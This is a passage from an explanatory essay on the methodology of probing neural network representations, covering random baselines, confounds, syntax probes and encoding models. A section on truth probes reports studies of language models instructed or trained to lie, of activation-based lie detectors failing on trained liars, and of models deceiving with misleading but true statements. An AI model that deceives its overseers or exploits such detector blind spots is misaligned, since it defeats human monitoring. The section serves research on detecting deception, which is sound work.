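Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first N points that some surface achieves. If one such surface passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the labelling can be extended in two ways. Otherwise it can be extended in only one. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the labellings can be extended in two ways, and

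C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

Repeating this step gives the formula. A probe's constant term means its surface need not pass through the origin, and it counts as one more dimension. For the toy network's two layers, d is therefore 3 and 4. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings when d is 3 and 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16 when d is 4, the same counts as in the toy control task.

For vectors the size of ELMo's, with d = 1,024, these are the shares of all labellings that a linear probe without a constant can fit perfectly:

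| Number of points | Share of labellings |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% |
| 1,900 | 99.97% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 2,048 | 50% |
| 2,100 | 13% |
| 2,200 | 0.06% |

For points in general position in d dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly fit 100 percent of two-class labelings at d points and exactly half at 2d. When d is large, the share drops steeply around 2d. ELMo's layers have 1,024 dimensions, so a perfect fit to 1,500 examples would not be evidence that ELMo encodes a variable, because a probe would fit random labels just as well.

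Accuracy on held-out data is the standard answer to this problem, since fitting coin tosses doesn't help a probe label new points. Cover also calculated how often the training data leave a new point's label undecided, meaning that two surfaces could both fit the data but give that point different labels. If every achievable labelling is equally likely, this happens with probability C(N, d−1) / C(N, d), which is about 96 percent at 2,048 points in 1,024 dimensions and still about one in nine at ten points per dimension. Cover left out the tendency of real categories to form clusters, which a probe relies on when it does well on new points after training on few examples. Held-out success therefore shows that the labels follow some regularity in the vectors.

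In language data, this answer is only partly right, because the test words usually occur in training too. The Penn Treebank has far more than 2,048 training words, so a linear probe could not fit an arbitrary label for each occurrence. But if all the vectors for *the* lie close together, a probe that learns one label for *the* will give that label to every occurrence, including those in the test set. The number of dimensions should then be compared with the number of common word types, not the number of occurrences. This is why linear probes could predict many of Hewitt and Liang's random tags on held-out text.

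In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave each word a random, untrained vector and trained a probe with one hidden layer to tag parts of speech from these vectors. The probe tagged 90.2 percent of words correctly, compared with 89.9 percent for looking up each word's most common tag in the training data. The vectors contained no grammatical information, so the probe must have learned a lookup table from words to tags.

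### A random layer that computes XOR

Suppose the toy network's second layer consisted of three ReLU neurons with random weights instead of (a, b, ab). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the random draw produce whole numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b)
h₂ = ReLU(−a + 2b)
h₃ = ReLU(a + b + 1)

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
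| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The last column is the XOR of a and b, which a linear probe can now read exactly. The same is true of all sixteen yes-or-no functions of the two bits, even though the weights are random. This works because the four vectors, like those of (a, b, ab), are *affinely independent*, meaning they do not lie in one plane. For any four target values, some weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant therefore produces them.

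Some random draws of the weights would fail. If no neuron ever switched off, the layer would be a linear function of a and b plus a constant, and the XOR would not be linearly decodable from it. A wider layer makes such a failure less likely.

Random layers can't make everything decodable, though. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, so a layer needs at least 1,023 neurons before a linear probe can read every function of them. Twenty bits would need more than a million. Functions of only two bits need far fewer. A layer of 210 neurons could hold twenty bits and all 190 products of two of them, which is enough for a linear probe to read the XOR of any pair.

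Something similar may happen in trained language models. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 forum post, reports experimental evidence that models that linearly represent two features also linearly represent their XOR, even when the XOR has no obvious use. One possible explanation discussed in the post is that the XORs are accidents or by-products of other computation. The random layer above shows how such an accident can happen, so successfully probing a language model for an XOR is weak evidence that the model learned to compute it.

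### Probes on untrained language encoders

Zhang and Bowman also probed complete recurrent networks whose weights, including the word vectors, were random, and compared them with networks trained on language modelling, translation and other tasks. Besides parts of speech, they probed for *supertags*, 1,327 labels that describe how each word combines with the words around it. The table gives percent accuracy, with both networks probed at the first recurrent layer. The trained network is a language model that had seen 63 million sentences.

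| Source of the prediction | Parts of speech, all probe data | Parts of speech, 1% of it | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag of each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Trained network | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network is only three points behind the trained one on parts of speech. It also beats the lookup table by almost 14 points on supertags, because its recurrent connections mix neighbouring words into each vector. With 1 percent of the data, it falls below the lookup table on both tasks, while the trained network loses only two points on parts of speech.

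Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, so they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a vector. Every trained network did worse on this task than the untrained ones. Training had therefore made word identity harder to extract and grammar easier, which is good evidence that the trained networks' advantage does not come from memorized neighbours. But all these probes had a hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't show how a linear probe would perform.

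Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, applied logistic regression to the outputs of random networks that received pretrained word vectors. They combined the word vectors of a sentence into one vector of 4,096 entries in three ways: a random projection of each word vector followed by pooling, a random recurrent network, and an *echo state network*, a recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so that old inputs fade. On ten standard tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the best random method on each task was on average 1.7 points behind InferSent, a trained encoder that used the same word vectors. It was on average 0.4 points ahead of Skip-Thought, which took about a month to train but used older word vectors.

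They also ran probes for particular properties of sentences, with these percent accuracies:

| Property | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | Skip-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Number of the subject | 81.5 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
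| Two clauses swapped | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

A probe can often predict tense and number from individual words, and training the encoder adds little on these tasks. For tense, InferSent scores 86.8 percent and an untrained network on the same word vectors scores 86.6. Training adds more on tasks that depend on word order, although the untrained echo state network still detects swapped words better than InferSent does.

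Transformers give similar results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because they hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper recommends a test in which the researcher runs the same probe on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and computes

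p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but the test found no significant difference between the trained network and its random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it found a significant difference only at the middle layers.

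The sentiment result does not show that training contributed nothing. Each probe had only 900 training sentences, and BERT's vectors in that version have 768 entries, so a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of the training set. With so few examples, a real difference might go unnoticed. The random copies probably gave the probe information about which words each sentence contained. A probe can still learn from an average of random word vectors that *awful* tends to occur in bad reviews.

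### What a layer inherits from its input

Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector h by an invertible table of weights A, so that its output is h′ = Ah. A probe with weights w on the input has an exact counterpart on the output, with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw, because

((A⁻¹)ᵀw) · h′ = w · A⁻¹Ah = w · h

If an invertible linear map is applied to a representation, any linear probe on the original has a matching linear probe on the result that gives every input the same score. The map therefore does not change what a linear probe can decode, although a penalty on large weights may make one of the two probes harder to train. Nonlinear invertible functions also preserve the information, but they can change whether a linear probe can decode it.

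A linear map into more dimensions can't add linearly decodable information either. Wieting and Kiela's probes identified the word in a sentence 87.5 percent of the time from 300-dimensional pooled word vectors and 97.1 percent of the time after a random projection to 4,096 dimensions. Because the projection is linear, the increase must come from a nonlinear step, such as taking the largest value of each entry across the words, or from one probe being easier to train.

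Transformers are not linear, but *residual connections* add each block's output to its input instead of replacing it:

h_next = h + f(h)

When a residual block adds f(h) to its input h, a probe with weights w outputs w · h + w · f(h) at the next layer. The first term is the probe's previous output, and the second is what the block added along the same direction. If the second term is small or unrelated to the variable, the variable stays linearly decodable even if no block has processed it. This tends to happen but isn't guaranteed, because a block can also cancel the first term or obscure it.

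*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests how strong the tendency is by using linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. The probes explained about 45 percent of the variance when applied to the model's word vectors, before any transformer block. When the researchers kept these vectors but gave all the blocks random weights, the probes still explained about 38 percent at the last layer.

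### Posteriors in networks that mostly copy

Inheritance can also make a network seem to have performed a sophisticated calculation. A *Bayesian posterior* is the probability distribution that an ideal observer would assign to an unknown quantity after seeing the evidence. Orhan and Ma suggested in 2017 that networks trained only to give good estimates develop internal representations of posteriors. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025) repeats two of their tasks. In one, a network has to estimate a quantity from two noisy signals, much as a person might locate something by both sight and hearing. Each signal consists of the activity of 50 simulated neurons. The strength of their responses varies from trial to trial, which changes how reliable the signal is, so a good estimate must take reliability into account.

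Probes could decode the posterior from the hidden layer of the trained networks, but other probes could reconstruct most of the input from the same layer. The study included a control network whose hidden layer copied the input, and most of the trained networks resembled it. Since the input determines the posterior, a powerful enough probe can calculate the posterior from a copy of the input.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the mistake of crediting the network with the probe's calculation the *readout fallacy*. The same mistake can occur with readouts other than probes. Orhan and Ma also froze a network trained on two signals and connected it to a larger network that received a third. The combination made optimal estimates, which suggested that the frozen network supplied the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that the combination would have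 done equally well if the frozen network had passed on its inputs unchanged.

The first study used nonlinear probes to decode the full posterior, so their success bears more on the problem of unlimited readers than on linear decodability. The study's linear probes are more relevant here. They decoded the posterior's variance, which measures how uncertain the ideal observer would be. In networks that started from small weights, training did not consistently raise the linear probe's score above its score on the copying network.

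Kalburge and Lengyel propose that a layer represents a posterior in the strong sense only if it contains the posterior and discards everything else about the input. That requirement is too strict for "encodes", since the toy network's second layer would fail it for the XOR just by keeping its whole input. They also allow for a weaker kind of representation, in which the layer keeps other information but a linear decoder can easily extract the posterior. The toy layer meets that standard for the XOR. Comparing the layer with its input is enough to avoid crediting a mere copy with a computation, so the layer need not discard anything. The usual wording obscures this distinction. For example, the abstract of *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, another account of this work, says both that the networks "encode Bayesian posteriors" and that what they do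 is akin to re-representing the input.

### Which difference counts

Defenders of probing can rightly reply that trained networks usually beat these baselines, and that the size of the lead is the evidence. Even a small lead can matter. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, a three-point lead in part-of-speech tagging removed almost half of the untrained network's errors, and the lead grew to twenty points when the probe had little training data. However, a lead supports a claim only if the baseline is the right one for testing that claim.

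| Claim | Baseline for the same probe |
|---|---|
| The network's computation made the variable linearly decodable | The input vectors |
| Training did so, not the architecture | Copies of the network with random weights |
| Training the upper layers did so, not training the word vectors | Copies with the trained word vectors and random weights above them |
| This particular layer did so | The layer before it |

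In the Pythia experiment, the trained model was clearly ahead of the copies with random blocks by the final layers, and the paper concludes that it learns to encode space beyond what the word vectors contain. But that conclusion requires the trained layers to explain more than the 45 percent of the variance that the word vectors explain. A layer that explained 42 percent would beat the random copies despite having lost some of the information in the word vectors.

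Wieting and Kiela argue that a fair baseline for a trained encoder with 4,096 dimensions is a random encoder of the same size, not 300-dimensional word vectors. How the random weights are drawn also matters. Their echo state network did better than their random recurrent network, probably because they could tune more of its settings, so a carelessly chosen random network can make training look more effective than it was. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the vectors among the possible comparisons. These are useful for claims about individual neurons but not for linear probes, because a rotation is an invertible linear map and leaves a linear probe's best score unchanged.

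### Can a variable be encoded if nobody trained the network to encode it?

If "encoded" means accessible, an untrained network can encode a variable. A linear probe decodes the XOR from the random layer above without error, regardless of where the weights came from. The paper on dead salmons takes the same view of BERT. It warns that layers that fail its test for parts of speech still contain the information, since much of it was available from the word vectors and the random layers preserved it.

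A network can also *use* a variable carried by an untrained layer. Suppose we freeze the random layer and train only an output neuron to report whether a and b differ. The neuron could learn the weights 1, 1 and −1 and the constant 1, and the network's answers would then depend on the XOR in a layer that never changed. *Reservoir computing*, a branch of machine learning, trains a linear output on a fixed random network in the same way. A more familiar example is word identity, which is decodable from random word vectors and which every language model depends on.

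An untrained baseline can refute the claim that a network *learned* to encode a variable, which is what many probing papers are meant to show, but it can't refute the claim that the network encodes the variable. Many variables are linearly decodable from a random network with a random output, but that network performs no task, so it encodes none of them if encoding requires use.

To test whether a network learned to encode a variable, a researcher could choose one that no linear probe can decode from the input, such as whether the two nouns in a sentence are both singular or both plural. If she chooses the nouns independently, with half of each singular, this agreement is an XOR, and a logistic probe on the two word vectors gets no usable information about it. She could then probe the trained network and many randomly initialized copies, varying the number of labelled sentences and testing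 only on nouns that the probe had not seen. A copy with random word vectors will fail on new nouns because its vector for *cabinets* contains no information about being plural, so the informative copies keep the trained word vectors and have random layers above them. If those copies do as well as the trained network at every amount of data, training the upper layers did not make agreement easier to decode. If they stay at chance while the trained network needs only a few hundred sentences, training made agreement linearly decodable. She could then find the layer where the trained network starts to outperform the copies, randomize only that layer's weights, and check whether the advantage disappears.

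## Whether the probe reads the named variable or a correlate

Even if a probe does better on a trained network than on all its untrained copies, the difference may come from a variable other than the one the researcher named. A probe is trained only to predict the labels, so it will use anything in the vectors that helps. A *confound* is a second variable that correlates with the named one in the data and lets the probe succeed without it.

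### A confound that matches 95 percent of the labels

Suppose a researcher probes a layer for whether a verb's subject is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is plural and the noun nearest the verb is singular, but in most sentences the two have the same number, often because they are the same word. Say they match in 1,900 of her 2,000 test sentences, and half of the subjects and half of the nearest nouns are plural. Suppose also that the layer records the number of the nearest noun and nothing else about the subject. The table compares a probe on this layer with a probe on another layer that records the subject's number, but with random errors in 5 percent of sentences.

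| What the probe reads | Right when the nouns match (1,900) | Right when they differ (100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the nearest noun | 1,900 | 0 | 95% |
| Number of the subject | 1,805 | 95 | 95% |

The two probes have identical overall scores, but on the 100 mismatched sentences one is always wrong and the other is right 95 percent of the time.

The first layer carries about 0.71 bits of information about the subject, out of a possible 1, all of it through the nearest noun. If C is that noun's number, then I(Z; R | C) = 0, so the vector adds no information about the subject beyond what C provides.

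The usual safeguards don't show whether a probe reads the subject's number or the nearest noun's. New sentences from the same source contain the same confound, and random control labels remove the correlation with both nouns. Comparing against an untrained network doesn't help if training made the nearest noun's number easier to read.

Accuracy on mismatched cases shows what a particular probe reads, not everything the layer makes accessible. If the layer holds both variables, a probe with a penalty on large weights may rely on the nearest noun's number because that number produces larger activations. To test whether the subject's number is also accessible, the researcher has to train a new probe on data in which the two numbers vary independently. If they never differ in her data, she has no mismatched cases to test.

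### Neighbouring words, meaning and distance in syntax probes

Many early studies assumed that a probe given one word's vector couldn't work out a sentence's grammar, because it never saw the other words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that probes can often recover nearby words from that vector. They trained probes with 64 hidden units to name a word's neighbours from its vector, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. On BERT's context-free input layer, the probes were right 6 to 12 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 62.3 percent for the next word at layer 3 and 51.2 percent for the previous word at layer 2. For words two places away, the best accuracy was 24.2 percent.

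Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose the *context-only hypothesis*, that a grammar probe may use only the identities of neighbouring words and learn the rest of the task itself. They argue that none of the common baselines can rule it out. Even random recurrent layers may hold the neighbouring words in a form that is harder for the probe to use than the trained network's.

Restricting the probe didn't settle whether it reads the named variable or a correlate either. Probes trained to name the dependency between two words did better on BERT's input layer than on its layer 6 until they had more than 1,024 examples. Joining each of ELMo's context-free word vectors to a copy of itself added no information, yet probes did better on the doubled vectors than on ELMo's first contextual layer at up to 2,048 examples. Comparisons on small datasets can therefore depend on irrelevant details such as duplicated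 vector entries.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments show that neighbouring words can be decoded, but not that grammar probes rely on them. They also don't show that these words alone would be enough to match a real grammar probe's accuracy, so the hypothesis remains a possible alternative explanation.

Meaning is another possible confound. A probe might link *dog* to *chased* because dogs chase things, whatever the grammar of the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with two probes for the distance between words in a dependency tree. One was the *structural probe*, which learns a table of weights B such that

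‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j in the tree

The other, the *perceptron probe*, learns the same kind of distance but is trained on whether the resulting tree is correct. The researchers trained both probes on ordinary English, then replaced many of the words in the test sentences with invented words with the same part of speech and grammatical form. They call the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

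With the perceptron probe, the share of correctly identified links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but BERT still beat the strongest context-free baseline by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, scored by rank correlation with the true distances, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

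Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they don't conclude that the networks lack syntax. The first conclusion needs some caution because the invented words also changed the networks' input. A network may analyse a sentence less well if it has never seen half the words, and the probe's score would then fall even if the probe read only syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell recommend training probes on nonsense sentences as well as testing them that way, but they didn't have enough invented words to do it.

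Later tests on larger models point to a different confound, the distance between words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes' accuracy depended little on how predictable the words in a sentence were, but heavily on how far apart they were. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between subject and verb was enough to cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes therefore rely partly on the tendency of grammatically linked words to be close together. They still found links far more accurately than the baselines did, so closeness can't be the whole explanation.

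Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) compared 32 open-weight models and found that the results of syntax probes on a model did not predict how well the model did on grammar tests. This could be because the probes partly read something other than syntax, or because the models don't use what the probes read.

### Truth and the word "not"

"Paris is the capital of France" is true, and "Paris" and "the capital of France" also often appear together in text. It is hard to tell whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements reads truth or this association. Adding *not* separates the two, because it reverses a statement's truth but leaves the association unchanged. A probe that read only the association would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Across both kinds of statement, truth would be the XOR of two other variables, whether the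 parts are associated and whether the statement contains *not*.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. They ran the tests on LLaMA 30b, according to their summary in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. For example, classifiers trained on true and false affirmative statements didn't carry over to negated ones. This shows that those classifiers don't read truth in general, but it doesn't show whether they read word association or something else.

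*Truth is Universal* addresses negation and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy and detects more complex, realistic lies with 95 percent accuracy. Some classifiers that use activations can therefore avoid the earlier failure. That failure may also have depended on the model, since more capable models seem to represent truth more consistently across negation.

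If a model obeys an instruction to answer deceptively, as in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, it replies "False" to true statements, so a probe for truth could instead be reading the planned reply. In Liars' Bench, a dataset that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to train lie detectors, a reply counts as a lie only if the model received an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. A probe could partly succeed by detecting the instruction, so the study also scores its probes on other types of lie.

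*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a larger scale. It tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on lies induced by a prompt in 31 open-weight models, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie, after checking the models' hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. Both activation probes did much worse. A method that judged the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. The probes had learned a correlate of prompted lying that is a poor guide to trained lying.

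A perfect truth probe could also fail to measure the variable a researcher cares about. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that people who use truth probes to detect deception assume that deceiving always means lying. He found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that reads only whether a statement is false would miss this kind of deception.

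### Reasoning types that coincide with datasets

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a confound that always matches the label. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks for each of three types of reasoning: deductive (applying rules), inductive (generalizing from cases) and abductive (choosing the best explanation). Each type came from its own dataset, as is common in such studies. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100 percent accuracy. A probe for the dataset was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels divide the tasks identically.

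The datasets differ in format, with two possible answers in the abductive tasks and four in the others. Sahoo and colleagues trained a regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

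That conclusion doesn't follow, because the regression included the dataset. Suppose one activation were 1 for deductive tasks, 2 for inductive tasks and 3 for abductive tasks because the model tracked the type of reasoning. The dataset would predict those values exactly, and subtracting the prediction would leave 0 for every task. More generally, the subtraction gives all three groups practically the same average vector. A logistic probe trained on groups with equal averages can do no better than ignore the vectors, so accuracy near chance was almost guaranteed, whatever the model represents.

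Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have removed information about reasoning along with format. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave this for future work. The number of options is probably not the main cause of the probe's accuracy, because in their other control the probe remained nearly perfect on the two datasets that each offer four options. Differences in vocabulary and subject matter could explain this, but so could a difference in reasoning.

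They also report evidence that doesn't depend on the subtraction. When they pushed the activations from one type's average towards another's, the model corrected 40.0 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 31.7 percent for random pushes of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so the difference could easily be chance, though the test was small, with at most 15 tasks. The study shows convincingly that 100 percent accuracy on such data is no evidence that a model represents reasoning types, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such representations.

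### What each remedy excludes

A *matched pair* is two inputs that share the suspected confound but differ in the named variable. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" have the same nearest noun, so a probe that reads only that noun gives the same answer for both and is right about exactly one. Its accuracy on a set of such pairs is 50 percent.

A researcher could test the context-only hypothesis in the same way. In "The horse raced past the barn yesterday", *raced* is the main verb. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", *raced* describes a horse that somebody raced, and *fell* is the main verb. The two words before *raced* and the three after it are the same in both sentences. If a probe tells the two uses apart across many such pairs, it can't be relying only on words within three places of *raced*. Matched pairs rule out whatever the two inputs share as an explanation,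 but a researcher can deliberately match only the confounds she has thought of.

A researcher who can't write new inputs can instead shuffle the labels within each level of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this to control for position. The researchers had a model reason in writing, then copied the hidden state from each position in that text into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state *recovering* if it led to the right answer and *failed* if it didn't. States from early positions recover more often than later ones, so a probe could predict the labels partly by reading the position.

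One control gives every position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the questions, separately at each position. If 30 of the 100 states at the tenth position are labelled as recovering, 30 still have that label after the shuffle, but they are a random 30. A probe that reads only position should do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The table gives the average AUC over 25 tasks.

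| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The mean within-position selectivity, which is the real score minus the last column, is 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although it was only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causes. Position alone therefore can't explain the scores.

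Question difficulty could still explain part of the results. If states from easy questions recover more often at every position, a probe that reads difficulty will do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the link between a question and its labels. To exclude difficulty, the researchers would have to compare recovering and failed states from the same question at similar positions.

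*Transfer tests* check whether a probe still works on data from a different source, where the original confound may be absent. In the same study, a probe trained on one task beat chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, for each model. For Llama, the average AUC was 0.71 when both tasks involved the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they didn't. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored barely above chance on other tasks, with average AUCs of 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen. The real probes therefore read more than position, and part of what they read is common to the tasks.

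If a probe transfers to new data, it wasn't relying on a confound that is missing or reversed there. It could still be reading one that both datasets share, such as difficulty, which varies within every task. Failed transfer is harder to interpret because the probe may have read a confound, or the network may represent the variable differently in the new setting, as it might with invented words.

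### Predicting the activations instead

A researcher can also predict the activations from several variables at once. Neuroscientists call this an *encoding* model, as opposed to a *decoding* model. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that a decoding model tests whether a variable is predictable from the activations and ignores everything else in them, while an encoding model measures how much of the activations' variance a set of variables explains.

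Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, fit a linear regression from a full set of variables to a layer's activations. They then leave out one variable or group of variables at a time and measure how much the unexplained variance, 1 − R², rises.

In the example with the two nouns, suppose one activation equals the grammatical number of the nearest noun, coded as 0 or 1. A regression on both nouns' numbers explains the activation perfectly, and it still does if the subject's number is left out. If the nearest noun's number is left out instead, the unexplained share of the variance rises from 0 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because the two variables agree in 95 percent of cases and so have a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A decoder can therefore predict the subject's number from this activation with 95 percent accuracy, even though the subject's number adds nothing to the regression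 once the nearest noun's number is included.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) shows this problem in a transformer whose data come from known variables arranged in a tree. Linear probes read a parent variable with an R² of 11 to 23 percent whenever a layer encoded its children, only because parents and children are correlated. The study therefore relies on a joint regression that predicts activations from the variables.

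Shen and colleagues applied their method to BERT and to wav2vec2, a speech network. In wav2vec2, decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but leaving out the speaker's identity increased the unexplained variance less than leaving out phonetic information did. A high decoding score is therefore weak evidence that a variable accounts for much of the representation.

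For text, they compared a group of syntactic variables with fastText's context-free word vectors. Leaving out either group increased the unexplained variance, and they conclude that the networks encode syntax beyond what the words alone explain. However, the syntactic group also includes sentence length and the word's position in the sentence. BERT adds position information to every word vector at its input, so position might account for some or all of the increase from leaving out the syntactic group. The regression also doesn't include the neighbouring words, so the result doesn't exclude the context-only hypothesis.

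An encoding model controls only for the variables in it, and only in the form the researcher gives them. It also measures how much of the variance in the network's activations a variable explains, not how easily the variable can be decoded. A variable may explain very little of the variance and still be easy to decode and important to the network.

### When the correlate is part of the variable

Defenders of a probe can reply that some correlates are part of the variable itself. Linguists identify nouns largely by where they occur and which endings they take, so a probe that reads "comes after *the*" and "can take a plural *-s*" is reading much of what makes a word a noun. Controlling for both would leave little for the probe to detect. A similar problem may arise with reasoning. A model might write longer answers because it reasons differently about deductive problems. If so, removing response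 length, as Sahoo and colleagues did, removes an effect of the difference they were looking for.

This is a good objection to controlling for everything that correlates with a variable, but some correlates still need controls. The number of answer options isn't part of deduction, because the same deductive problem can have two options or four. Meaning isn't part of syntax either on the definition that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell adopt, which treats Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical but meaningless. If a correlate can change while the variable stays the same, a probe that follows the correlate is reading something other than the variable in those cases.

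Variables such as "noun" are harder to test because they have several cues, and no single cue is present in every noun. A researcher can remove one cue at a time while keeping the others. A probe that combines the cues should lose a little accuracy each time, while a probe that depends on a single cue should fail when that cue is removed. She needs to decide beforehand which cues count as part of the variable. Otherwise, she could dismiss any failed control by saying that it removed the variable itself.

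### Making the correlates vary independently

To test whether a probe reads the subject's number, a researcher could write sentences that vary the number of the subject and of the noun nearest the verb independently, and use adverbs to vary the distance between subject and verb. If the probe reads the subject's number, changing *keys* to *key* in "The keys to the cabinet" should move its score across the threshold, while changing *cabinet* to *cabinets* should barely affect it. If the opposite happens, the probe reads the number of the nearest noun.

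She would then train a new probe on the balanced sentences and test it on nouns left out of training. If the layer makes only the nearest noun's number accessible, the new probe's accuracy will stay at 50 percent. If the new probe succeeds where the original failed, the layer does make the subject's number accessible, and the original probe had learned to read something else.

The same design works for truth if she varies negation and the instruction to lie independently of whether the statement is true. For reasoning types, she would need deductive, inductive and abductive problems with the same format and vocabulary, as Sahoo and colleagues also recommend. A probe that succeeds could still be reading a correlate she hasn't thought of, so she should look for what its remaining errors have in common and vary that property in the next set of sentences.
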